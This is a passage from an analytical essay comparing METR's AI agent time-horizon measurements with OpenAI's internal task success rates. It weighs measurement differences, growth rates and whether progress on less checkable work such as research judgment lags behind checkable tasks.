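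But OpenAI's two percentages are for tasks of two hours or more, so this version of the calculation extrapolates a long way to reach 16 minutes. The 50% horizon is much closer to the data. If the predicted curve is as steep as GPT-5's was on METR's tasks, the gap at 50% is about 22-fold instead of 33-fold. METR's side of the comparison is also an extrapolation.

The tasks also differ. Unlike METR's tasks, a researcher's request may be vague, depend on last week's conversation, or turn out to be impossible because the idea behind it doesn't work. Critics raised the problem of impossible tasks with Naam. If nobody could have completed 15% of the tasks, the 80% horizon for the rest would be about 33 minutes, twice the horizon for all the tasks.

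The human times differ even more, because METR times people who are new to the project. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know their own code, the same job would get a much shorter time from OpenAI than from METR. In METR's original paper, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on a handful of METR's own software issues.

METR and OpenAI also count success differently. METR's scoring program passes or fails the final result. OpenAI's 46% counts only tasks that agents finished without help, so one clarifying message from a researcher excludes a task. If more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed an intervention in October, the success rate with help allowed was above 70%, more than twice the unaided 35%. This estimate combines two reports that may count differently. The Rundown AI notes that the September charts left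 out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably made the agents look better.

Two of these differences are easy to put into numbers:

| Assumption about OpenAI's tasks | Gap at 80% success |
|---|---|
| As Naam calculated it | 33-fold |
| 15% of the tasks were impossible | about 16-fold |
| A newcomer would need five times as long | about 7-fold |
| Both | about 3-fold |

The assumptions are guesses, and OpenAI has not published what is needed to replace them with measurements. They do show that differences in measurement could account for most of the 33-fold gap. Google's 41-fold gap may have similar causes. In its safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google found no significant end-to-end speed-up of its AI research and said that people remained involved even where agents had taken over some parts.

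Naam still has an important point, because someone who gives an agent a real job cares whether it gets done, and a fairer comparison would not raise the 46%. METR's chart was not a forecast of that number, though many people have read it as one.

### Whether the gap is growing

Naam also claims that the gap keeps widening, which matters more for the future than how large it is. A fixed error in the human times would change the size of the gap but not how fast horizons grow, as ErnestScribbler found for METR's data.

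The same two-point curves give a mixed answer:

| OpenAI's internal horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Measured at a 50% success rate, agents inside OpenAI improved almost as fast as on METR's chart, where time horizons double about every 3.6 months, but at an 80% success rate they hardly improved. Naam's claim uses the 80% figures, and an optimist could use the 50% figures from the same data to argue nearly the opposite.

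The slow growth at 80% is odd because Nguyen and Fithian found that horizons grow most easily in that range. One possible reason is that some of the requests fail for causes that have little to do with length. If 15% of the tasks were impossible in both months, the 80% horizon grew from 17 minutes to 33, a doubling in about seven months. Another possibility is that agents have learned to do harder jobs while still failing a persistent share of easy ones, as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect. Published success rates for tasks under an hour would help distinguish these explanations.

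Anthropic's use of Claude could have provided a second case, but the published evidence is too limited. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision. Claude produced some of the ratings behind the 26% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR's published estimate of the speed-up is for well-specified tasks, so it can't show whether messier work has sped up as much.

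### A lasting gap or a later start

If agents improve at the same pace on other work as on checkable work but start 33-fold lower, they would still reach today's level on checkable work after about five doublings. That would take about 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or about two years at the five-month pace of OpenAI's 50% horizon. At the pace of its 80% horizon, it would take nearly eight years, and by then the agents' record on checkable tasks would have moved much further ahead.

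Several results, including the exponential trends METR found in other domains, suggest that progress on less checkable work started later. GDPval scores rose by 35 points in six months, even though only people could grade the documents. Opus 5.5 designed better evaluations than any model from the previous year. Both kinds of work also require skills such as planning and writing, so it would be surprising if none of the progress carried over.

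The gap between checkable tasks and other work may last because of how developers train models. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and a program can grade a million attempts at a proof overnight. Developers can also train on people's ratings, but these cost more, take longer to collect and reward work that merely looks good. When the task is choosing a research direction or a product to sell, the results may take months to appear and may depend on luck. If most of the recent speed-up came from training with automatic checks, models' judgment could keep improving but fall further behind their performance on checkable tasks.

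At present, the later start explains more of the evidence for short, well-described work. For long work with slow feedback, the evidence is too weak to favor either explanation, because the judgment tasks are few, the Remote Labor Index scores are old, and OpenAI's mix of tasks kept changing. OpenAI could correct for the changing mix by giving its current agents a sample of the tasks from March. METR could make a similar comparison for judgment by having its staff score every new generation of models on one fixed set of assignments, without telling the staff which model wrote each answer.

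People can also make some jobs more checkable. Anthropic did this by showing Claudius what each item had cost. A program could also compare deliveries with orders, or refuse a second bread order on the same day. Decisions about what to sell are harder to check. Fable's funeral business in MMM-Bench had to pay for advertisements to test whether strangers wanted its programmes.
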